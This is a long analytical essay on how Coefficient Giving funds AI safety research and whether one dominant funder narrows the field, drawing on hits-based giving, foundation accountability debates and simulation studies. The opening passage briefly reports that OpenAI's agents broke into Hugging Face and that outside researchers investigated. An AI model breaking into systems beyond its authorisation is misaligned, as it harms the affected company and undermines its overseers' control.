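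Other organisations' use of the work is better evidence, because they had no reason to flatter the funder. Coefficient Giving points out that the UK AI Security Institute now works on the kind of safety measures that Redwood pioneered. It also points out that evaluators test new AI models for dangerous hacking skills with Cybench, a benchmark whose development at Stanford it supported. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

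Berger thinks such work is a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast and AI companies should not regulate themselves. The Redwood case partly supports him. Nobody could have built that expertise in the weeks after the break-in, so some funder had to pay for it years earlier, before its use was obvious. But that funder could in principle have been a government agency.

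### Ideas that a panel would reject

Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He imagined two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the safe grant. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail if a success would be large enough.

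His historical cases included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. He conceded that looking at successes may make risky giving look better than it is, but replied that these donors were already among the most prominent in their areas, so he had not picked them from a large pool. His reply addresses the number of donors he chose from, but not how many comparable bets failed.

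Expert panels sometimes reject ideas that turn out well. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously disliked the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They funded him but strongly recommended that he drop it. He put almost all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. He could still pursue it on public money because the reviewers had only advised him against it.

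To avoid such misjudgements, Karnofsky gave up several rules that a public agency would consider basic. His staff did not need strong evidence before recommending a grant. They consulted experts without deferring to them, although he would have worried if no expert agreed. He wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought compromise among many people tends to produce defensible grants but seldom extraordinary ones. In 2016, he and Tuna gave the formal sign-off.

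He also didn't expect Open Philanthropy to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff, anticipating the public write-up, would avoid a good grant whose merits were too complicated to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff argue for a grant internally, and other staff wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

This part of Karnofsky's case bears most directly on accountability. If he is right, the prospect of having to explain a grant afterwards changes what people recommend, even though the explanation doesn't delay the grant. But he presented this as a fear about his staff and didn't name any grant they had dropped. Specialists can also follow a complicated case that would baffle the general public, so the fear is a stronger argument against general publicity than against review by informed outsiders.

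Another drawback of hits-based giving is that it takes a long time to judge a funder by its results. Suppose a funder makes ten grants and believes that each has a 10% chance of great success. If the funder is right, all ten will still fail about 35% of the time. If it is badly overconfident and the true chance is 1%, all ten will fail about 90% of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely if the funder is overconfident as if it is right. Forty in a row would be about 45 times as likely, but a funder that makes a few large grants a year might need a decade or more to make that many.

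As early as December 2016, *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post by an outsider in the effective altruism movement, proposed a study of how often such grants succeed. Coefficient now asks investigators to forecast each grant's odds of success and tracks the forecasts. This helps staff check whether the grants they rated at 10% succeed about one time in ten. Coefficient's updated essay on hits-based giving is also more cautious than the original, warning that the organisation's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. That is a reason to prefer safer grants when the calculated values are close.

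### The Howard Hughes study

If Karnofsky's reasoning is right, funding that tolerates failure will produce more great successes and also more flops. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing NIH-funded scientists with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit that funds biomedical research. HHMI typically supported scientists for five years and usually renewed the support at least once. It let them change direction and expected some of their experiments to fail. A typical NIH grant paid for a particular project with defined results, ran for three to five years, and was hard to renew after a failure.

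The main difficulty was that HHMI picks people who are already exceptional, so a simple comparison would credit HHMI for their talent. The economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes from charities such as Pew and Searle. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH money.

They then estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the people HHMI chose. A comparison scientist with an estimated 50% chance of appointment received nine times the weight of one with a 10% chance, because the weights follow the odds (1 to 1 versus 1 to 9). The economists dropped 49 scientists who had no comparable scientist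 in the other group. For the remaining 417, they measured how much each person's output changed after the appointment date, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% of all life-science papers by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. That figure is less secure because it comes from comparing the two groups of scientists without also comparing their output before and after the appointments. The groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, so a funder who checked after three years would have seen no benefit.

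Azoulay and colleagues note several limits to this result. HHMI scientists had more money and published no more papers per dollar than the others. HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The scheme combined long terms, freedom to change course and expert feedback, so the study can't show which mattered most. It also covers an elite group, which ordinary grant applicants may not resemble.

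Even if the effect is entirely real, the study measures what happens when a funder gives *researchers* freedom. It does not compare funders that answer to nobody with funders that answer to someone. HHMI's investigators also faced a demanding review. At the end of each term, they submitted their five best papers from that term and a short plan, and defended their work before eminent scientists from outside HHMI. About 15% lost their appointment at the first review, which was lenient, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second, which depended much more on results. Each review took six weeks, against at least three months for an NIH application.

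The natural lesson for a grantmaker such as Coefficient is to give good people long, flexible grants and then review them seriously. If the lesson also applies to the funder, it supports having outside reviewers who meet every five years, look at its best grants and forgive the failures, rather than having no reviewers. The study does help the case for private money in one respect. Azoulay and colleagues note that the NIH has to spread its support across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, while a private foundation can ignore those pressures.

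### Whether private donors should have this power

A funder might use its freedom well without having any good claim to it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner complained that a perpetual charitable foundation answers to neither a market nor an electorate, and compared it to a hereditary monarch with even fewer restraints. He was criticizing foundations that outlive their donors. Good Ventures' donors are alive, sit on its board and presumably want their money to do good. This eases some of the worry about waste, but it doesn't address the concern that they hold power without outside control.

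Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, largely accepts the complaint. He considers foundations oddities in a democracy because they have little accountability, can follow a donor's wishes forever and enjoy generous tax subsidies (Reich, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*). But he defends them with two arguments in a Boston Review essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken "government orthodoxy" by giving more people a say in which public goods exist. The discovery argument is that they can take risks on social policy over a longer period than companies or elected officials can.

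Reich came to rely mainly on the discovery argument, since ordinary people's donations can also supply pluralism. According to Stanford University's summary of his later book, *Just Giving*, he argues that mass giving should decentralise power and foundations should pursue discovery. His defence of foundations' privileges therefore holds only if they produce discoveries, and in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* he said he didn't know whether they do.

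In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, Larry Kramer, who had just become president of the Hewlett Foundation, argued that wealthy individuals are a far greater oddity than the foundations Reich criticised, because they need not disclose what they do and face none of the limits on lobbying that bind foundations. Reich replied that the public subsidises foundations through the tax system, but Kramer had already pointed out that it also subsidises rich people, for example through low taxes on capital gains. Kramer's point matters in practice for donors like Tuna and Moskovitz, who already use an LLC alongside their foundation, because stricter rules for foundations alone could push money into forms that disclose less. Reich observed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that several technology billionaires had set up LLCs at least partly to avoid foundations' transparency requirements.

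Kramer also felt accountable to public opinion. Reich agreed that reputation can restrain a foundation but thought it was the wrong restraint, because a foundation protecting its reputation will avoid risks. If he is right, reputation, the main check that outsiders have on Coefficient, works partly by discouraging the risky grants that justify its freedom.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings accepts that pluralism and discovery are valuable, but doubts that a democracy should rely on the rich for them. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, her reply to Reich in Boston Review, proposed spreading these functions more widely, for instance through public grants awarded by juries or lotteries. Reich thought such a scheme would differ little from existing public agencies, which politicians can punish; the US Senate had just voted to cut off nearly all of the National Science Foundation's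 support for political science. He added that discoveries made by foundations cost taxpayers less, because most of the money is private.

In her later work, Saunders-Hastings argues that large gifts can subordinate people even when the results are good, because those who depend on a donor must seek the donor's favour. A generous and wise donor still has that power over them. An AI safety researcher whose salary depends on one fortune is in roughly this position. One reply is that nobody forces the researcher to take the money, and the job might not exist without it. Coefficient can also say that it tries to use its power lightly. Karnofsky wanted to back strong leaders with few or no conditions, and Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

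These replies are good but incomplete. A laboratory that expects a renewal decision next year may fit its plans to the funder's tastes without being told to, and it can refuse the funder much more easily if someone else would pay for its work. The funder's power over the laboratory therefore depends heavily on how many other funders there are.

### The discovery argument with one dominant funder

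Reich's defence of foundations also depends on the number of funders. Some of his critics proposed a ceiling on foundations' assets, but he saw no pressing need for one because government spending is far larger than what foundations give. At the time, the Gates Foundation gave about $3 billion a year to all its causes, while American governments spent over $600 billion on schools alone. A foundation that small beside the public system can fund unusual projects that might fail, because the schools will carry on if they do.

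HHMI also worked beside a much larger public funder. It spent almost $700 million a year when the NIH had a budget of $28.4 billion, about forty times as much. HHMI's selection panel treated NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could run a laboratory. The best evidence for patient, risk-tolerant funding therefore comes from a private funder that was small compared with the NIH and drew on its judgements.

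Coefficient supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so if it misjudges an approach, that approach may get very little money from anyone.

Suppose an unusual but excellent proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. With a single funder, it gets money 30% of the time. With five funders who judge independently, at least one says yes about 83% of the time. If the five share the same friends, reading and advisers, they will mostly agree, and the chance falls back towards 30%. Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them backs a harmful proposal. But discovery, as Reich describes it, needs variety in judgement, which a single funder's freedom from control does not provide.

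Education offers a partial precedent. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013), the historian Diane Ravitch wrote that foundations such as Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller once worked as Reich describes, trying diverse ways to improve schools and tolerating failure. After they receded, she came to object to a coordinated campaign by some of the largest foundations for controversial changes to public schooling. Reich suspected that she disliked the policies more than the coordination, and that she would have cheered if Gates, Broad and Walton had promoted policies she favored. He may be right, but coordination matters even to someone who likes the policies, because if they are mistaken, fewer people have the money to try something else and find out.

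In his essay, Karnofsky assumes there are many funders. He preferred a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them, and the better ideas gain support as their merit becomes clear, to one where everyone must agree beforehand. He also told his staff to study other funders, since a proposal that another funder declined may have a flaw. A dominant funder benefits less from both approaches, because few others can act on ideas it dislikes, and it learns less from their refusals when they have little money to offer.

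Some of the arguments for freedom from outside control still apply when funding is concentrated. One large funder can still move quickly, ignore election cycles and pay for work that will not matter for ten years. In 2015 Coefficient fitted Reich's description of a private donor exploring a problem that most philanthropists ignored well. It dominates the field partly because it was early, and the discovery argument was strongest before much of a field existed.

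Coefficient tries to supply some variety itself. Berger says that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its grants across many possible futures, and the staff closest to each area largely shape its grants. Still, those staff work under the same chief executive, and most of their money comes from the same two donors. Coefficient acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. In October 2025 it also estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures funds. Coefficient was recruiting donors at the time, so it had a reason to estimate high. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the field's largest funder knows of better grants than some of those it makes, and other donors have not yet funded them.

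## How one dominant funder can narrow a research field

A funder that supplies most of a field's money influences how large the field grows and what it studies. Over time, the funder's choices can produce an *epistemic monoculture*, a field whose members share the same assumptions, methods and questions, and so the same blind spots. This can happen without favouritism or any wish for agreement, because grantmakers choose among the proposals they receive, applicants write with those grantmakers in mind, and grantmakers recruit founders for organisations they want to exist.

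### Selection, adaptation and recruitment

Grantmakers are best at judging work that resembles what they already know. Given two equally good proposals, a careful grantmaker will be surer of the one in a familiar line of research and will usually fund it. Coefficient Giving expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", because its staff want to concentrate on their most important bets.

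New donors would not necessarily broaden the field. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, but a shortage of grantmakers is holding up most of that money. If the new donors all hire the same few advisers, they will fund much the same kinds of research as existing donors do.

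Applicants adapt their proposals to a dominant funder's perceived preferences before the funder rejects anything. A researcher with two ideas, one of them for a benchmark, will propose the benchmark if they believe the main funder likes benchmarks. The other idea never reaches a grantmaker, so it isn't counted among rejected proposals, and the grantmaker may believe that nobody had it. This makes adaptation much harder to measure than the funder's selection among the proposals it receives.

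Recruiting founders gives a funder more influence, because the funder then supplies some of the ideas as well as the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, most activities that would help the world cope with transformative AI have no significant project, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

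In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders. *About Project Tailwind* lists talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful founder referrals as part of the call. Grants range from $200,000, enough to explore an idea for some months, to $200 million or more, according to the call's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, but founders may pitch others.

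If Coefficient is right about which problems nobody is studying, recruiting founders to work on them widens the field. But its staff can advertise only the gaps they have noticed. They also automatically filter out submissions that don't bear directly on catastrophic risks from AI. That is a reasonable way to handle a large number of proposals, but it could reject someone who thinks catastrophe will grow out of ordinary harms, such as people's increasing reliance on AI advice, before a person considers the argument.

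### A funder that can judge only nearby ideas

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin used a computer simulation to study how a central funder's method of choosing projects affects what a field discovers. He adapted an earlier model that treats research as a landscape, laid out on a grid where each square is a possible project and neighbouring squares are similar projects. The height of a square is the project's significance, roughly how much its result would eventually contribute to human wellbeing. The simulation scatters hills of random size across the grid, and only the modeller knows where they all are.

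Avin then places researchers on random squares, one for every 200 squares, with grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the researcher adds the height of the current square to the field's running total and proposes to move to the highest neighbouring square. These researchers compete with newcomers, who propose projects on random squares, and the funder awards as many grants as have just ended. About one candidate in five succeeds. After fifty simulated years, Avin compares the totals under different funding rules.

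| Rule | Who gets the grants | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The candidates on the highest squares | An all-knowing funder, used as a benchmark |
| Best visible | The highest candidates among those close to past or present projects | Peer review |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random | Several scholars' proposals for random selection |
| Old boys | The original researchers, for ever | A funder that admits no newcomers |
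| Triage | Half by "best visible", half by lottery among candidates too far away to judge | Peer review with a reserve for unfamiliar work |

The "best visible" rule represents a funder that backs what it understands. In the main version, the panel can judge a project only if it lies within about two squares of one already started. Avin based this range partly on an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in which reviewers' scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

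A circle of that size covers 21 squares, so with one researcher for every 200 squares, the panel can judge at most about a tenth of the landscape at the start. A newcomer with an excellent idea anywhere else gets no funding, because the panel can't tell that it is excellent.

Discoveries also change the landscape. A completed project's square drops to zero, since making the same discovery twice adds little. A major discovery lowers the squares around it and raises a new hill at a random location, representing the new questions it opens. Many of these hills will be where the panel can't see them.

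The all-knowing funder does best. On large landscapes, the lottery does significantly better than peer review because it keeps sending people into unexplored areas. Avin also varied how far the panel could see on a grid of 150 by 150 squares. The lottery was ahead when the panel could see two or three squares, and triage stayed ahead of peer review even at four or five. At five squares, the panel could judge up to almost half the landscape from the start, so even a funder that can assess much of a field can gain from setting aside some money for work it can't assess.

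Several of Avin's assumptions favour the lottery. All his researchers are equally able and complete every project, so a random draw never funds someone who can't do the work. The hills are scattered at random, so unfamiliar ideas are no worse on average than others. In real science, many proposals look strange because they are bad, which is why the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended peer review as a barrier against cranks. Avin also leaves out harmful projects. Some AI safety research could help people build more dangerous systems, and a funder that chose proposals at random would sometimes pay for it. Each comparison between rules is averaged over only five runs.

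Avin's model also differs from Coefficient in that its funder only chooses among the proposals it receives, whereas Coefficient also recruits founders. A funder that recruits could deliberately send founders into unexplored areas, which no rule in the table does, or it could crowd them into areas its staff already know. Project Tailwind could do either, depending on whom it funds, and Coefficient launched it too recently for anyone to tell which.

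### An honest field that reaches the wrong answer

Unlike Avin's funder, the drug company in Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) has a favourite theory. The paper shows how such a funder can mislead a field even when every researcher in it is honest.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would also prevent fatal heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies gave their funding to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and paid for conferences where such researchers shaped the discussion. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

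The companies could shape the field without changing anyone's mind. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took their money. Funded researchers published more, wrote the textbooks and advised the drug regulator, and eventually even researchers without company money used the quick test. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. They are estimated to have caused tens of thousands of deaths or more.

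The money may have biased these doctors without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a model in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they currently think better. They share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

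Researchers in the model use different methods, so the same treatment can look better in one laboratory than in another. The simulation draws each researcher's success rates at random around the true ones. The drug's true rate is 45%, but a researcher who counts calmer heartbeats as success might record 52%. The company funds every researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money only pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.

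Researchers leave from time to time, and each newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field. The chance of learning from a particular researcher is proportional to the number of trials that researcher runs. Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, each running 75 trials, and a company pays for 100 extra trials for each of three who use its preferred method. Without the money, those three would train the newcomer 16% of the time. With it, they run 525 of the field's 1,725 trials and train the newcomer 30% of the time. As more researchers leave and are replaced, the company's preferred method spreads through the field.

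Even without a company, a field whose methods vary more is less likely to settle on the better treatment, because some of those methods make the drug look better than it is. Company money lowers the chance further, and more money lowers it more. When everyone uses the same accurate method, the money has no effect because the company has no one to favour. Variety helps Avin's researchers explore, but here it lets the company favour researchers whose methods suit its drug.

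Holman and Bruner found that independent money can make the damage worse unless it comes with further restrictions. A public agency that funds the most productive researchers will count trials that a company paid for, and so favour the researchers the company already funds. This could happen in AI safety too. If a smaller funder treats a Coefficient grant as a sign of quality, its money adds to Coefficient's influence, even if it comes from a different donor.

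The drug company profits whenever its drug sells, but Coefficient's donors gain nothing if a useless safety method becomes popular. Holman and Bruner's model shows how a funder's preference becomes a whole field's preference, which is harmful only if the preference is mistaken. If Coefficient's staff tend to favour methods that work, the same process will spread good methods faster.

AI safety shares one problem with the heart drugs. Researchers can measure a model's benchmark score in weeks, but nobody can yet observe whether a safety method will work in systems far more capable than today's. A funder who likes measurable progress will be drawn to benchmarks.

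Well-funded groups also hire and train more people. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress with data and benchmarks, is roughly tripling its capacity after Coefficient's staff recommended a $68 million renewal over three years. That is more than double what Epoch had received in the previous four years. Epoch may well deserve the money, but more newcomers will now learn its way of working, as they would in the model.

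### The malaria dispute

In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo in which Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, warned that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research could stifle diversity of views among scientists. Kochi wrote that many leading researchers belonged to a "cartel" whose members' funding was linked, which gave them reason to protect one another's work. As a result, he said, the WHO was finding it harder to get independent reviews.

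A dominant funder can leave a field with few independent judges even if the research stays varied, a problem that neither Avin nor Holman and Bruner include in their models. An agency that wants a disinterested opinion has to find an expert who neither receives the funder's money nor hopes to, and in a small field there may be hardly any such experts.

The foundation's side had good replies. Malaria research had been badly neglected before the foundation's money arrived, so the realistic alternative to a field with one dominant funder may have been a much smaller field. Part of the quarrel was over giving infants preventive doses of an antimalarial drug during routine vaccination visits. Researchers with Gates money favoured this, but Kochi thought the evidence was weak. The foundation asked the US Institute of Medicine for a review, and in 2008 its committee judged the approach worth further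 investment. In 2010 the WHO itself recommended it for parts of Africa.

The people Kochi distrusted turned out to have a good case on that treatment. But the outcome also depended on the Institute of Medicine and the WHO, which were outside the group of grantees and had enough standing and expertise to examine the evidence. AI safety has government institutes that could do some of this work, but no body that settles which methods practitioners should use, as the WHO does in health.

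### The evidence from AI safety

The clearest figure, now dated, comes from an outside analyst who went through Open Philanthropy's public grants database in 2024 and found that 68% of $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for everything else, including research on what happens inside AI models.

The count was incomplete, since Coefficient later put its technical team's total for 2024 at $46 million. Benchmark grants were also to be expected that year, because in late 2023 Open Philanthropy had put out a call for benchmarks that test AI agents. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a lasting prejudice against other research, but it shows how much one themed call can shift a year's funding.

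Open Philanthropy's next big call for proposals, early in 2025, was much broader. It covered 21 research areas, from attacks on AI models to theoretical work, and Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on it. This is good evidence against the charge that it funds only one kind of research. But its staff chose the areas, so the call doesn't show which ones a different funder would have added.

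A deeper worry is that researchers and their funders already think alike. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied four parts of the field: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting newcomers and producing knowledge reinforce each other in the field because both grew out of effective altruism and related movements. This kind of close description is good at showing how shared assumptions spread, but without a comparable field that had many funders, it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of like-minded people having started the field. Researchers and funders may well have agreed before any grants were made.

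Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic evidence about one possible blind spot, research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about such work. Researchers in every discipline valued it more than they practised it. Technical researchers rated human methods less favourably, relative to technical ones, than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated across disciplines the least.

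Bo and colleagues also asked what stood in the way of human research, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, well above a preference not to do such work (1.3) or worries about careers (0.9). Cost explains much of the shortage. One interviewee had to abandon a study budgeted at about $300,000 after losing a large grant, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. Even an unbiased funder who wanted many papers for the money would end up with very little human research.

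The survey provides no direct evidence of how Coefficient affects these choices. Bo and colleagues suspect that calls with technical titles discourage researchers from writing human-centred proposals, which would be a case of adaptation. They inferred this from the wording of calls, using programmes run by OpenAI and the British government as examples, and didn't measure any drop in proposals.

Supervisors also exert pressure. One doctoral student described quietly fitting topics they cared about into a thesis that an adviser would still see as AI research. But an interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen promising signs that funders were becoming more open to sociotechnical work. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably liked human research more than most of their colleagues.

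The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is also broader than its name suggests. It seeks contributions from fields that include cognitive science and information theory, with grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more.

Coordinal Research, a startup that failed, is an example from the applicant's side. Its founder wanted to build a platform to automate AI safety experiments. The startup applied to several funders in early 2025 and received no grants, but an investor put in $125,000. Coefficient later showed interest in a narrower idea, an organisation that would automate the replication of research, and the founder sent it a one-year budget of $1 million. Coefficient declined in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience.

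When the founder explained the closure in May, they complained that nonprofit AI safety work effectively has one big funder, which applicants have to convince. The founder thought this favours research credentials and bets that people already agree on. The founder also regretted refusing to estimate numerically how much the project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Such estimates had seemed meaningless, but the founder came to think that making them up would probably have been wiser. If other applicants reach the same conclusion, grantmakers will receive estimates that the applicants don't believe.

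This is one disappointed applicant's account, and the founder also named other causes. One person was trying to do three jobs, a friend couldn't work out how to use the product, and AI companies kept releasing tools that did much of the same work. Coefficient may have been right to say no. Other funders hadn't paid for the project either, so this isn't clearly a good idea that died because one funder disliked it. The change of plan, from a general research platform to the replication service that Coefficient had shown interest in, is better evidence of narrowing.

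### A $160 million bet on theory

A nonprofit called Resolution is the strongest counter-example to the idea that Coefficient funds only what is easy to measure. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organization, which launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Its researchers look for principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in testing will also behave well elsewhere. Their methods include mathematical proofs about training procedures, under simplifying assumptions, and theories of how neural networks learn.

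In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* reported Coefficient's support for Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The base grant alone is almost four times the $28 million in the 2024 analysis. Much of Resolution's work is mathematical and slow to produce results that a layperson could check, so it's hard to argue that Coefficient's staff aren't interested in such research.

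The grant was also a response to narrowing elsewhere. Resolution says that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. The companies fund that research themselves, so a dominant philanthropist can't be the cause. Researchers may converge on the same topics, whoever funds them, because current models need urgent work and are easy to experiment on. If so, a large independent funder can widen the field by paying for what the companies neglect.

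Resolution concentrates theoretical work in a single organisation. Its founders include researchers from Timaeus, previously a separate nonprofit, and from the AI Security Institute team that ran the Alignment Project. They think theorists will make faster progress by talking every day than by working in separate groups that compare notes every six months. To protect variety, several research directors will have substantial freedom over topics and hiring, although all report to Irving. The founders acknowledge that they may draw experienced people away from other new organisations. They also don't plan to train researchers who still need close mentoring, and they worry that this could hurt the next generation.

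Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it can show results. A theorist who disagrees with Irving's directors can still apply to other organisations, several of which are also growing. Resolution plans to spend a small part of the base grant on outside research and shared infrastructure, so some of the theorists who don't join will be applying to Resolution for Coefficient's money.

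## How a funder's mistakes are found or go unnoticed

Nobody will know for years whether Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution was well spent. Coefficient can expect clearer results from a tuberculosis vaccine trial that it supports through the Gates Foundation. Researchers gave the first doses early in 2025 (Berger, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025). When the trial ends, they will compare people who got the vaccine with people who did not, other specialists will check the analysis, and the funders will either pay for a larger trial or stop.

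A funder can learn from its mistakes through a feedback loop. It makes a decision, the decision has an outcome that people can observe, someone competent judges the outcome, the judgement reaches the funder, and something changes as a result. The funder may fail to learn if any of these steps is missing, and AI safety grants have trouble with all of them.

### Where the loop breaks

A funder can err by backing a bad project or rejecting a good one, and rejections leave very little evidence to examine. The report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which covers the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, lists 825 applications and 159 acceptances. Those figures don't show what happened to the other 666. Some applicants presumably found money elsewhere, some gave up, and a few may have had better ideas than the people who were funded. Coordinal's founder wrote publicly about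 being turned down, but most rejected applicants have little reason to do so. It is even harder to detect when applicants trim their ideas to suit the funder.

Grants that go ahead also get less scrutiny than one might expect. In October 2023 the head of Coefficient's technical grants listed what a good grantmaking team needs, including enough time to review what its large grants had produced, and said her own team was nowhere near that standard. When a funder closes, nobody may be responsible for reviewing its grants. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange whose fortune it was giving away. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, was still asking readers which of the fund's grants had done the most harm.

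Nobody can yet test a safety method on far more capable systems, so people judging the work have to rely on papers, hires and adoption by AI companies. They disagree about how much each is worth. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked people who know AI grantmaking to assign weights to about 80 AI safety accomplishments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*. In a second survey, he asked them to predict his own answers so he could separate differences in outlook from random noise.

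Some outsiders try to judge grantees. Manifund runs Trace, a public database that lists AI safety grants from many funders alongside outside reviews. The database's page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* covers a group that trains reporters to write about AI. The group has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient. One reviewer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the centre was in good shape and could point to "at least one person" it had sponsored who went on to do good work. He would have been happy to see it get more money, but he wasn't sure that the area needed more investment. Another reviewer, Marcus Abramovitch, is also one of the centre's donors. Comments like these help small donors choose where to give, but they are weak evidence for judging grants of that size.

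The people who know most about a grant are usually hoping for another one. A grantee that gets 89% of its money from one source would take a serious risk by publicly criticising that source's judgement. Funders can also misjudge criticism made in private. In a comment on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a researcher who had criticised Coefficient and then had three calls with its staff described the difficulty. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, so the grantmakers can't easily tell a disinterested view of the field from a sales pitch. The researcher also thought that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise good work on the hardest parts of alignment. This is one critic's opinion, but even if it were true, Coefficient would have trouble learning it from applicants.

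If two funders of similar size backed different approaches for ten years, anyone could compare their results, which could make up for some of these gaps. No such comparison was possible in 2025, when Coefficient gave nearly seven times as much as Longview, the next largest funder. Even a well-founded judgement from an outsider has no effect unless the donors or staff choose to act on it.

### The slow start on technical safety

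Coefficient's clearest public admission of a mistake in AI safety came in March 2025, when Berger wrote that it had been too slow to fund technical research. He said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and was "now playing catchup".

Berger gave two main reasons, trouble hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The second shows how a funder can make a mistake by relying on past results. Staff found those results poor and held back, but AI models had improved so much that the results were no longer a good guide. Researchers could now test on real systems what they could previously discuss only in theory, and Berger thinks Coefficient was too slow to see how this changed the value of technical work.

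Insiders had noticed the shortfall long before. In the October 2023 post, written to attract recruits, the head of technical grants said that spending was far below where it should be and could easily double with more staff. Until the week before, she had been the only person focused mainly on those grants. She had recommended about $25 million so far that year, roughly as much as Coefficient had in all of 2022. The programme had changed leaders and direction several times since 2015, and she had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might work on safety. When a reader asked why Coefficient hadn't started hiring six months or a year earlier, she replied that she had become a grantmaker less than a year before and had spent her first months dealing with the consequences of FTX's collapse.

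Other outsiders asked why there was money to train hundreds of newcomers in AI safety but so little to employ them afterwards. The analyst who went through Coefficient's grants database in 2024 calculated that technical funding outside evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The database was incomplete, so the real fall was probably smaller, but the analyst was right that something was wrong.

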